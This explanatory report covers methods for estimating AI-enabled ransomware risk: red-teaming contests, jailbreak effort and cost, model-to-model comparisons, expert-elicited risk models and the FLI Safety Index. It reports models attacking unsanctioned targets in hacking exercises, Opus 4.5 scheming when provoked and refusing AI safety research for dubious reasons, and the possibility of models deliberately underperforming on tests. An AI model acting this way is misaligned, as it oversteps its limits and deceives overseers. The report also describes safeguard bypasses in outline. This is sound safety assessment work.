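Gray Swan runs public contests in which people compete to make AI models misbehave. In one, held with the AI Security Institute, entrants tried to produce 44 harmful behaviours fixed in advance and shared $171,800 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2025). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse another, which it describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Gray Swan's *Latest News* gives the exact totals for that contest. The most recent contest is Hazard Hunt, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports its results.

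| Contest | Participants | Models | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI Security Institute, March–April 2025 | Open to the public | 22 | 1.8 million | 62,000 successes (3.4%) |
| Analysed with CAISI, reported in March 2026 | 464 | 13 | More than 272,000 | Every model failed at least once |
| Hazard Hunt, 16–27 November 2026 | 4,508 | 26 | 5.7 million | 157,308 successes (2.8%) |

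Hazard Hunt shows that real attempts can be far from independent. If every attempt independently had a 2.8% chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, but only 1,179 of the 4,508, about a quarter, had any success. Those who did averaged 133 successes each. Many of the others may have given up early, and success rates ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across models. Even so, a few skilled people who reuse what works probably account for much of the total, so the average rate is a poor guide to what a capable gang could do.

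In the 2025 contest, Gray Swan kept participants' work more independent by allowing one registration per person and prohibiting participants from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after the contest ended. The contest also shows how much a success rate depends on which attacks are counted. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on the contest, reports success rates near 100% against every agent tested on a benchmark that the organisers built from the contest data. The 3.4% success rate is an average over all attempts in the contest, including the failed ones, while an attacker who already knows what works would have a success rate closer to the benchmark's.

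CAISI found that attacks that beat more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. So a new model's resistance to attacks collected from weaker models is poor evidence that it is robust. CAISI wants security tests to keep changing partly for this reason, and partly because real attackers look for new methods and adapt them to their targets.

The first two contests were about attackers turning AI agents against their users, but a ransomware gang would itself be the user. The AI Security Institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is closer to that case. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, expert testers found one general method that obtained prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent. The Decoder reports that the testers developed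 the method in six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version of the safeguards worked.

The six-hour figure comes from one successful search. If failures turn up at a constant rate, that result is compatible with an average search time of 2 to 117 hours (90% confidence interval). Several teams working separately would narrow that range much more than one team working for longer.

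The effort needed to break a model's safeguards varies widely between models and subjects. Davies (2025), who leads the AI Security Institute's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. Davies also found that testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. A developer therefore cannot assume that safeguards that work well against biological misuse will work equally well against ransomware.

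Testers can also measure effort in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but the estimated cost was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### A found failure and a failed search

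One confirmed failure proves that the unacceptable behaviour is possible in the version and conditions tested. Ten thousand later attempts without a failure would suggest that it is rare or hard to reproduce, but not that it is impossible. The failure alone does not show how many criminals would find it or how much harm they would do with it.

When testers find no weaknesses, that is evidence only against weaknesses they could have found. One way to measure what they can find is to plant a known weakness in one version of the safeguards without telling them. If they miss it, their failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist.

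OpenAI's tests of Astra show how much the result can depend on how testers search for attacks. Neither known attacks on its cyber safeguards nor systematic variations of them produced a successful exploit on the benchmark. The four private organisations also found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. But OpenAI's own search for new methods found ways to get help with developing attacks, so the other three results alone would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were. The company then took steps to block these methods.

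Part of OpenAI's automated testing of Astra used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 such hours looking for general ways around the safeguards of the earlier GPT-5.6. These searches are very large, but nobody knows how to convert computing time into the hours a gang would need, so the figures cannot be used directly in the formula for tester-hours.

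Two tests of Astra's own conduct gave opposite impressions. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol extremely hard hacking exercises and placed targets nearby that they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warned that this was limited evidence about other tasks, since the test had covered only two planted services. Later that month, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in a different set of simulated exercises. Both tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards. The results are compatible, because a model can respect a limit in one setting and ignore it in another, but nobody could have predicted the institute's finding from OpenAI's result.

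Finding a failure reduces risk only if someone fixes it. Davies's team passes its findings to the developers, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 significant findings by outside evaluators and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so. An assessor should still treat a failure as open until independent testers have tried the original method and new variations on the repaired version, because a developer can block one method without removing the underlying weakness.

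### The risk factor for ransomware

In the ransomware scenario, an assessor can use a boundary test when estimating how likely a gang is to get the model's help with a step such as running malicious code. The assessor can then include this likelihood in the total estimate as a separate factor that reduces the uplift in the success rate.

One gang's chance of success can understate the risk, because gangs can share what they find. Suppose each of the ten gangs in SaferAI's baseline spends 40 hours looking for a way around the safeguards, and the true success rate is at the upper bound from the 400-hour test. Each gang then has a 26% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. If that gang sells its method, the other nine no longer need to find their own. The assessor therefore has to estimate how quickly a working method would spread and how soon the developer would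 notice and block it, because the boundary test measures neither.

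## Comparing a model with earlier models and other risks

A developer whose red-team test gives each gang a 26% chance of getting past a model's safeguards still has to decide whether that is a lot. The figure would be reassuring if last year's model had let half the gangs through and little harm had followed. It would be worrying if last year's model had stopped nearly all of them. An assessor can make four such comparisons:

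| Compare the new model with | Question in the ransomware case | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier model | Will gangs succeed more often than they did with last year's model? | How much harm last year's model does |
| The same task without AI | How much does the model add to what gangs can do alone? | Whether another model would help them as much |
| Other available models | Could gangs get the same help elsewhere? | Whether the harm from all the models together is acceptable |
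| A better-known risk | Is an extra $28 million a year a large loss? | Whether people would accept this risk as readily as the known one |

### Testing a new model against an old one

The Frontier Model Forum calls comparing a new model with an earlier one a relative capability assessment. The comparison can support a release if the new model is weaker than one the developer has already judged safe without safeguards. It can also support a release if the new model is about as capable as one that specific safeguards have made safe, provided the new model gets similar safeguards.

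Testers have to treat both models alike, with the same style of prompts, and check that neither was trained on the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on a 2025 mathematics competition without writing out its reasoning, but Anthropic attributed this to leaked answers. A low score can also mislead if the model refused the questions or deliberately did badly.

Benchmarks may also miss a new kind of ability. A model that can operate a computer might help a gang more than a model that scores higher but only writes text, so the Forum wants specialists to judge whether a new ability changes the risk. Developers can also decide in advance to run a full assessment after a certain gain in score or a certain length of time, however far the model seems to be from a threshold.

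### The continuity argument for Opus 4.6

Anthropic used a broader form of this reasoning in its February 2026 risk report. If each model resembles the last in design and scale, experience with the old one is evidence about the new one. Opus 4.5 had been in wide use, and neither Anthropic nor the outside researchers who studied it had found a viable attempt at sabotage. Opus 4.5 was also bad at hiding its scheming when Anthropic deliberately provoked it into scheming. Anthropic therefore thought it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 could scheme well enough to undermine all of Anthropic's tests without being caught.

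The argument works only if Opus 4.5 was safe enough, the difference between the models is small, and people use the new model much as they used the old one.

A record without serious incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If a model has been in use for three months without a serious incident, and incidents happen at a constant rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate is still about 12 a year. Incidents can also go unnoticed. Anthropic monitors most of its own staff's coding work with the model, but for outside use it relies partly on affected users to report problems. Independent testers can find problems the developer missed. The AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons, which Anthropic's own tests had not shown. Anthropic calls this the closest thing to a counterexample to its claim that problems seen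 in use generally appear in testing first.

Anthropic described the changes from Opus 4.5 as moderate and redacted part of the explanation. It did publish one measurement of how well each model solves mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, which is useful because a model that has to write out its plans cannot easily hide them. Under the better of two test conditions, both models succeeded half the time on problems that take a person about 3.3 minutes. The models may still differ on other skills, so a developer worried about ransomware should compare them on each step of an attack.

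Changes in how a model is used are the hardest to check from inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged that it knows less about how others use its models than about its own use. Customers may give a better model wider permissions and less supervision, and a cheaper model may attract more criminal gangs. Account records and customer surveys would show some of these changes, though the surveys would probably miss criminals.

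### Ranking Opus 4.8 below Mythos Preview

In May 2026, Anthropic applied a similar argument to Claude Opus 4.8, which it judged less capable overall than Claude Mythos Preview. Because Mythos Preview had not crossed the thresholds for novel biological weapons or automated research, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 had not crossed them either. It ran automated biology tests but no expert red-teaming or uplift trials, and it did not repeat its staff survey. Relying on the Mythos Preview assessment saves a great deal of work, but any mistake in it carries over to Opus 4.8.

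The ranking had exceptions. In a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by DNA suppliers, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes its grading program wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and it does not use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Even if the program was wrong, that would not show that Mythos Preview is the stronger model. Anthropic could have settled the question by correcting the program and regrading both models.

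Opus 4.8 also did slightly better at predicting how well RNA sequences would work, with a rank correlation of 0.786 against 0.768. Anthropic then added a measure covering only the top 5% of sequences, on which Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214. The new measure makes sense because a designer would build only the most promising sequences. But an assessor who can choose a measure after seeing the results can explain away almost any exception, so Anthropic should commit to this one before it tests the next model.

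The two models also had different users, because Anthropic released Opus 4.8 to the general public but restricted access to Mythos Preview. If a weaker model gives each gang 80% as much help as a stronger one but reaches ten times as many gangs, it does eight times as much harm. Anthropic did consider extra ways that general release could lead to sabotage, including inside governments and other AI companies. A less capable model can also be easier to attack. Opus 4.8 was worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, at resisting some hijacking attempts until Anthropic applied its safeguards.

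### Five small increases

Comparing each model only with the last one can hide a large change. Suppose ransomware losses start at $20 million a year and each of five releases raises them by 20%:

| Release | Yearly losses | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the original $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24.0 million | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| 2 | $28.8 million | $4.8 million | $8.8 million |
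| 3 | $34.6 million | $5.8 million | $14.6 million |
| 4 | $41.5 million | $6.9 million | $21.5 million |
| 5 | $49.8 million | $8.3 million | $29.8 million |

If five successive releases each raise losses by 20%, starting from $20 million, losses end up about 2.5 times as high (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). A rule that no release may add more than $10 million to the losses under the previous one would allow all five. The same limit measured from the original $20 million in losses would stop the third. If measurement error prevents the developer's tests from detecting differences smaller than 25%, every release will also look no more dangerous than the last.

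Developers can avoid missing a series of small gains by keeping a fixed reference point. A developer that starts a full assessment after a 40% gain should measure the gain from the last model it fully assessed, so that two successive 20% gains trigger one. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic measures uplift against what a well-resourced team could do with AI models no better than those of 2023.

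A fixed baseline gets harder to observe over time. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks carried out without advanced AI to become scarce as attackers build AI into their work in ways that are not obvious. Uplift studies can recreate the comparison, but even their control groups may change, as METR found when programmers in its study held back tasks. These studies also remove some obstacles that real attackers face. A tester who is given a mock company network, for example, does not have to find a victim. Because uplift studies are so expensive, the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically to measure the risk from AI in general, instead of once for every model.

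If the first four models in the table stay available, a developer can prevent only $8.3 million of harm a year by withholding the fifth. The total increase since the baseline is larger, at $29.8 million a year, because it includes the effects of earlier release decisions.

### If rivals already offer the same help

The same gap between the two figures appears when the other models belong to competitors. Suppose three companies are about to release equally capable models, and any one of them by itself would add $28 million to ransomware losses. If gangs need only one model, each company can truthfully say that its own release adds nothing, because the other two will be available anyway. But if all three companies release their models, the releases together add $28 million to losses.

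Anthropic therefore reports the risk that its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. It also reports the risk that would exist if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

A developer that relies on a rival's model should first check that the model is a substitute, meaning that it would give the same criminals the same help at a similar cost with its safeguards on. FAR.AI tested leading models and found large differences in how much it costs to get past their safeguards. A rival's model may also become unavailable. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies on safety.

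The Index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach certain red lines, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers argue that this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The companies have a case, since a careful developer that pauses alone may lose its customers to a careless one. Anthropic argues that being at the frontier lets it develop safety practices that others can adopt and gives it credibility with policymakers. But any company can say this about itself, and the benefit is hard to measure.

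A company should account for rivals' models when estimating how much harm it can prevent by holding back. Those models are a poor reason to raise the limit on total harm, because a limit that rises with every competitor's release would not constrain the total. If the total is already too high, no single company can bring it down, so a regulator or an agreement between companies has to. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the Index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

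### Comparing AI with a familiar risk

An extra $28 million a year is about 0.17% of the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI for 2024. It is also 140% of the $20 million that these gangs would have cost small firms without the model. Both percentages are correct, so the choice of comparison can make the same increase look trivial or alarming. The assessor should therefore choose a reference risk with similar victims and a similar period before seeing the estimate.

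Some comparisons cover only part of a risk. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons partly by reference to events at least as bad as COVID-19, which indicates severity but not likelihood. History can also be a poor guide when AI changes who can attack. When choosing which threats to study, Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or done little damage, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change that.

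### Asking which of two risks is greater

Experts who cannot put a figure on a risk may still be able to say which of two risks is greater. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a way of turning such answers into a ranking in 1952. Each risk gets a positive score, and the probability that an expert judges risk A greater than risk B is

P(A over B) = a/(a + b)

where a and b are the two scores. The analyst picks the scores that best fit all the experts' choices.

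Suppose experts judge ransomware against small firms a greater risk than phishing by hobbyists in 75% of comparisons. If the phishing score is set to 1, the ransomware score must be 3, because 3/(3 + 1) is 75%. If the experts also judge sabotage of small infrastructure sites a greater risk than ransomware in 60% of comparisons, the sabotage score must be 4.5, because 4.5/(4.5 + 3) is 60%. The formula then predicts that they will judge sabotage a greater risk than phishing in 82% of comparisons. If they do so in only half, a single scale does not fit their judgments, perhaps because they are thinking of likelihood in one comparison and severity in another.

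The scores 1, 3 and 4.5 give the same probabilities as 100, 300 and 450, because a factor common to every score cancels out of the formula. The ranking would therefore be the same whether all three risks were negligible or all three were disastrous. To find how large the risks are, the analyst needs a case of known size. If phishing of this kind costs $5 million a year and harm is proportional to the score, ransomware, which scores three times as high, costs $15 million a year.

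That proportionality is a strong assumption, because the scores measure how consistently experts choose one risk over another. If ransomware were only 10% more costly than phishing but every expert knew it, they would choose ransomware every time and its score would have no upper limit. The assumption can be checked against a second risk whose cost is known. If sabotage costs $45 million a year, it is nine times as costly as phishing, but its score is only 4.5 times as high. Fitting a curve through both known cases (a straight line on logarithmic scales) raises the ransomware estimate from $15 million to about $25 million.

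Sometimes a ranking is enough. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can disagree widely about yearly damage and still agree on which safeguard is worth most. A developer could use that agreement to choose between safeguards, but not to check a limit set in dollars.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, used a ranking to help select companies for its Index and an absolute scale to grade them. The ranking came from Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by people's choices between pairs of answers. For the grades, the Institute asked its panel to judge the companies against fixed standards instead of against each other.

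The fourth and latest edition appeared in July 2026. Seven experts volunteered to review nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. The experts included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford initiative behind the memo on risk tiers. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a 35-question survey. SaferAI supplied the indicators on safety frameworks and some of the evidence, but did not score the companies.

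Each expert graded the areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades with equal weight. An A counts as 4.0 and an F as 0.

| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
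| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

The table shows why a company's rank should be reported with its grade. Anthropic came first but received only a C+, and no company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, stresses that the panel also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". Letter grades also make some small differences look larger than they are. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score only 0.02 below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.

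The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places. They may well be safer, but they also gave the panel more evidence, and answering the survey is itself one of the indicators. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor safety from poor transparency and cannot verify what companies report. Some answers also contain little to verify. For example, in the *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the institute asked Anthropic why the company's whistleblowing policy was private. Anthropic referred the panel to its transparency page and wrote that it expected to publish more soon.

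Other features of the method are open to dispute. One indicator credits companies that endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which is as much a policy position as a safety practice. The institute chose panel members without conflicts of interest, but some hold strong public views. David Krueger, for example, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects broad agreement or a split between A and F. Different experts graded different areas, so a low grade in one area may partly reflect stricter graders.

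Comparisons over time are easier, because 35 of the 37 indicators come from the previous edition. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, both fall under current harms, so a change in the current harms grade may partly reflect their addition. One reviewer described this area as "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute agrees that the assessment probably understates the harm.

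eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs. A C+ cannot go into the ransomware calculation, but some of the indicators behind it can help an assessor judge the inputs. If a developer reports a low uplift, for instance, it matters whether the developer ran a trial with people and whether independent testers had access to the model before its release.

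## Combining the evidence in one risk estimate

Benchmark scores, expert estimates and tester-hours come in different units, and none of them is a number of ransomware attacks. To combine them, an assessor has to give each one a place in the calculation:

| Evidence | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The list of risk factors and the rule for combining them |
| Incident records | The value of each factor without AI |
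| Expert panel | The value of each factor at several levels of AI ability, with ranges |
| Benchmark score | The level at which to read off the panel's values |
| Red-team test | The chance that a gang gets the model's help despite the safeguards |

### From the hardest task to a step of the attack

The panel estimates how likely a step is to succeed if a given task is the hardest the model can do. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues have the panel do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The estimates are points on a curve that links a model's ability to the step's chance of success. When a new model comes out, the assessor can read the chance of success for that model from the curve without calling the panel back.

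The assessor first has to find the new model's position on the curve. This is awkward because models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. For the cyber report, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved about 20 of the 37 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran. They assumed it would have failed the five remaining tasks, and treated it as able to do the 20 easiest tasks and no others. The hardest of those took the fastest human team 45 minutes. Two other ways of interpreting the results gave nearly the same level.

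BountyBench was harder to interpret. The best system had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in a list of 47 ordered from easiest to hardest. The team added these ranks to get 113. It then credited the system with the 14 easiest tasks, because their ranks add up to 105 and including the 15th would exceed 113. The system had solved only two of those 14 tasks, but the other three it solved were far harder. The team calls the procedure imperfect.

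The panel had not considered every task, so the team used the nearest easier task that the panel had considered. On Cybench, this moved the human panel's starting point from a 45-minute task to an 11-minute one, which probably made the estimated uplift too low. On BountyBench, the report ranks the chosen task 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is correct, the task is above the system's level, and the team's rounding rule should have selected the task ranked third.

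Interpolation, which means drawing a line between the two nearest points, avoids the rounding. Suppose the panel gives a step a 24% chance of success with a model whose limit is a 42-minute task, and 36% with one whose limit is a 123-minute task. For a model whose limit is a 75-minute task, a straight line gives 29%. Treating each doubling of task time as an equal increase in difficulty gives 30%, which is nearly the same. The two methods differ much more beyond the last point. At a ten-hour task, the straight line gives 107%, which is impossible, while the other method gives 54%. A model that has saturated the benchmark may be anywhere beyond the last point, so it is better to use a harder test than to extend the line.

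### One hundred attempts and three steps

In an invented example, gangs using the new model make 100 attempts a year. They have to get into a firm's network, run malicious code and lock the files. The panel's median chances for these steps are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the calculation is

100 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 3.6 successful attacks a year

Nobody knows the three chances exactly, so the calculation should include the experts' ranges. SaferAI fits a curve to each expert's best guess and range for each factor. For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can be weighted towards either end. For quantities such as the number of gangs it uses a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution rescaled to run between a lowest and a highest value.

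A Monte Carlo program then draws one value from each curve and multiplies. The first draw might be 0.42, 0.22 and 0.55, which gives 5.1 successful attacks, and the second 0.25, 0.31 and 0.30, which gives 2.3. After many thousands of draws, the assessor sorts the results and reads off the 5th and 95th percentiles. The spread reflects the experts' uncertainty, but not the luck that would make the number of attacks vary from year to year even if the chances were known.

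A simpler curve makes it possible to check the result by hand. Suppose each chance has a 90% range from half its median to twice its median and follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale of ratios. (This curve sometimes gives a probability above 1. For the 0.4 step that happens in about 1.5% of draws, which is one reason to prefer the beta distribution in a real assessment.) The result depends heavily on whether the errors in the three chances are related:

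| Errors in the three chances | 90% range for successful attacks a year | Average of all draws | Share of draws above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.1–12 | 4.7 | 8% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.66–20 | 6.1 | 16% |
| Moving fully together | 0.45–29 | 8.0 | 21% |

The median is 3.6 in every row. If the errors are independent, the factor of two for each step grows to 2^√3, or about 3.3, for the product, because overestimates and underestimates often partly cancel. If the errors move together, it grows to 2³, or 8. Expected losses depend on the average, which rises with the uncertainty even when the median stays the same, so an assessor who wrongly assumed independence could underestimate them by about 40%.

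Some correlation is likely, because if criminals turn out to be better at using AI than the panel thought, the panel's estimates of all three chances will be too low. Jackson and colleagues add that a model useful for writing malware is probably also useful for avoiding detection, yet most current risk models treat such factors as independent. Estimating every correlation would be a lot of work, since five factors form ten pairs and the ten factors in SaferAI's ransomware scenario form 45.

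### Bayesian networks and drawing from one expert at a time

SaferAI represents part of this dependence with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow runs from one quantity to another that depends on it. Each node comes with the probabilities of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. In SaferAI's networks, the benchmark level points to the steps that depend on it, and each step also depends on the success of the one before:

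P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1 | level) × P(step 2 | step 1 succeeds, level) × P(step 3 | step 2 succeeds, level)

If the assessor is unsure of the model's level, the program draws the level first and uses it for every step, so a high draw raises all the chances together.

The program also takes all the factors in each draw from a single expert, choosing each expert equally often. Suppose Expert A puts the three chances at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, which gives 1.2 successful attacks a year, and Expert B puts them at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.5, which gives about 10. Half the results are then near 1.2 and half near 10, with an average of 5.7. If the program instead chose an expert separately for each step, three-quarters of the draws would mix the two experts' estimates. The average would fall to 4.2, and the experts would appear to disagree less than they do.

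This does not cover every kind of dependence. Expert A may be wrong in the same direction about all three steps, but the program draws each step separately within one expert's answers. The networks also leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of gangs, although Murray and colleagues expect more gangs to try an attack that works more often. Both omissions tend to make high losses look less likely than they are. Adding a node for a shared cause, such as the attackers' skill, would solve part of the problem, but someone would have to estimate its effect on every step.

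### Adding a red-team result

SaferAI's experts assume that attackers have full access to the AI model, so their estimates leave out the effect of safeguards, which a test can measure. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the risk estimate by the probability that an attacker gets this access. They left this probability out of their nine risk models because determined attackers could still get around most safeguards.

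The factor should apply only to the uplift. In the invented example, suppose the model helps with just one step, running malicious code, and raises its chance of success from 0.2 to 0.3. If red-team tests suggest that a quarter of gangs would get past the safeguards, the average chance is

0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.225

The safeguards reduce the expected number of successful attacks from 3.6 to 2.7. Without AI it would be 2.4, so the safeguards remove three-quarters of the uplift. Multiplying the whole 3.6 by a quarter would be wrong because it would give 0.9, fewer attacks than the gangs manage without AI. If the model helped with several steps, the program would need to set each gang's access once, not separately for each step, because a gang that gets past the safeguards can use the model throughout the attack.

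Even an imprecise red-team result can be good enough for the risk estimate. If the share of gangs with access could be anything from 5% to 60%, the expected number of attacks would be between about 2.5 and 3.1, which is a narrow range compared with the uncertainty about the steps.

Testers can also try the step itself, for example by attacking a mock network with the safeguards off. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and others, describes combining such data with expert opinion by treating the opinion as a number of imaginary trials. Suppose the panel's 0.3 counts as three successes in ten trials, and the testers then succeed in 12 of 20. The combined estimate is 15 out of 30, or 0.5, and the expected number of attacks with full access rises from 3.6 to 6. If the panel's estimate counted as 100 trials, the combined estimate would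 be only 0.35 and the expected number of attacks 4.2. The assessor should therefore decide how many trials the panel's estimate counts as before seeing the test results.

### Overlapping and conflicting evidence

When two pieces of evidence largely overlap, counting both in full makes the assessor too confident. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability that the new model gives gangs substantial help. The model then gets a high score on a benchmark, which is three times as likely if it gives such help as if it doesn't. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability, raises the assessor's estimate to 75%. The model also does well on a second benchmark that tests much the same skill. Treating that result as independent and equally strong evidence would raise the estimate to 90%, although the assessor has learned almost nothing new.

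A trial with human testers then finds no benefit, a result that is five times as likely if the model gives no substantial help as if it does. The probability that the model gives substantial help falls to 38% if the assessor counted only one benchmark, but to 64% if the assessor counted both, so double counting changes which conclusion the evidence favours.

Expert panels can also introduce overlap. Experts who have read a red-team report may lower their estimates because the safeguards seem strong. If the assessor then applies a separate access factor, the safeguards count twice. Telling experts to assume full access, as SaferAI does, prevents this.

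SaferAI avoids conflicts between benchmarks by linking each risk factor to only one. It mostly uses Cybench where cryptography or creative use of tools matters, and BountyBench where exploiting flaws matters. If a factor depended on both benchmarks, with five levels each, experts would have to consider 25 combinations instead of five. But using only one benchmark per factor ignores relevant evidence. The team hopes eventually to estimate a single underlying ability from several benchmarks, so that conflicting scores would widen the uncertainty in the estimate.

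Two results can seem to conflict and both be right because they measure different things. A benchmark, for example, may measure what a model can do alone, while a trial measures what novices can do with it. The assessor then has to decide which result better indicates what a ten-person gang could do with the model.

### What SaferAI's nine risk models showed

SaferAI ran its nine risk models at three levels: no useful AI, the best benchmark results available in late 2025, and saturation of both benchmarks. The late-2025 level combined Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score with the BountyBench result of an OpenAI coding tool running the o3 model, so it did not describe any single system. Compared with no useful AI, Murray and colleagues found the following at that level:

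| Quantity | General result | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | Rose in seven of nine scenarios, most for phishing by hobbyists | Fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | Rose in seven of nine scenarios | No improvement for state espionage or for data theft with bought passwords |
| Number of attacks | Mostly rose, especially for phishing and data theft | Fell for state espionage |

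At saturation, the estimated losses were significantly higher again. The simulated experts often pointed to a bottleneck that a stronger model would remove. In the scenario about sabotaging large infrastructure, for example, they thought that late-2025 AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to solve every benchmark task probably could. Models have since saturated Cybench, so the higher estimates are now the relevant ones for factors linked to that benchmark.

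The team divided each change among the four main risk factors on a logarithmic scale to find out what drove it. For example, if AI doubles the number of groups and raises the success rate by half, losses triple. The number of groups then accounts for ln 2 / ln 3, or 63%, of the change, and the success rate for the other 37%.

No factor dominated across the scenarios. The number of attempts per group was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts expected the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure to limit attempts. Among the steps of an attack, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, though this varied a lot. More skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than unskilled ones. There was also no clear sign that AI would let ransomware groups move from attacking small firms to attacking large ones.

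The uncertainty was wide, and in almost every scenario it grew with the AI's ability. For ransomware against small firms, a minority of very bad outcomes pulled the average of the human panel's distribution above more than three-quarters of the draws. Knowing any one of the four factors exactly would still leave much of the uncertainty. The error bars on the team's charts cover only the middle half of the results and leave out uncertainty about the baseline.

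Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures at this stage, but they think the results can help with comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. These comparisons also need care, because most of the uplift estimates came from simulated experts, who gave overly narrow ranges. Those narrow ranges may partly explain the two falls in expected loss.

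### A network built around a threshold

SaferAI's networks estimate how much harm a particular attack would do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* instead proposes networks to estimate whether AI has pushed a whole class of threats past a limit. They could output the probabilities that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. They would include defences as well as attackers, so they could show that a stronger model had raised the risk or that better email filters had lowered it.

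The worked example is phishing. One node represents how well AI writes phishing messages, another represents how well filters catch them, and the final node represents whether an employee opens a malicious email. The paper gathers evidence that could inform such nodes. In one experiment it cites, automated AI messages got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing, and an AI model detected 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

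A network of this kind can also work backwards from an outcome to its causes. Suppose AI wrote 20% of the phishing messages that a firm's staff received, and the click rates were the same as in the experiment. If an employee clicks on one, the probability that AI wrote it is

0.2 × 0.54 / (0.2 × 0.54 + 0.8 × 0.12) = 53%

SaferAI's networks cannot answer every question of this sort, because the team simplified them to calculate the overall chance of success.

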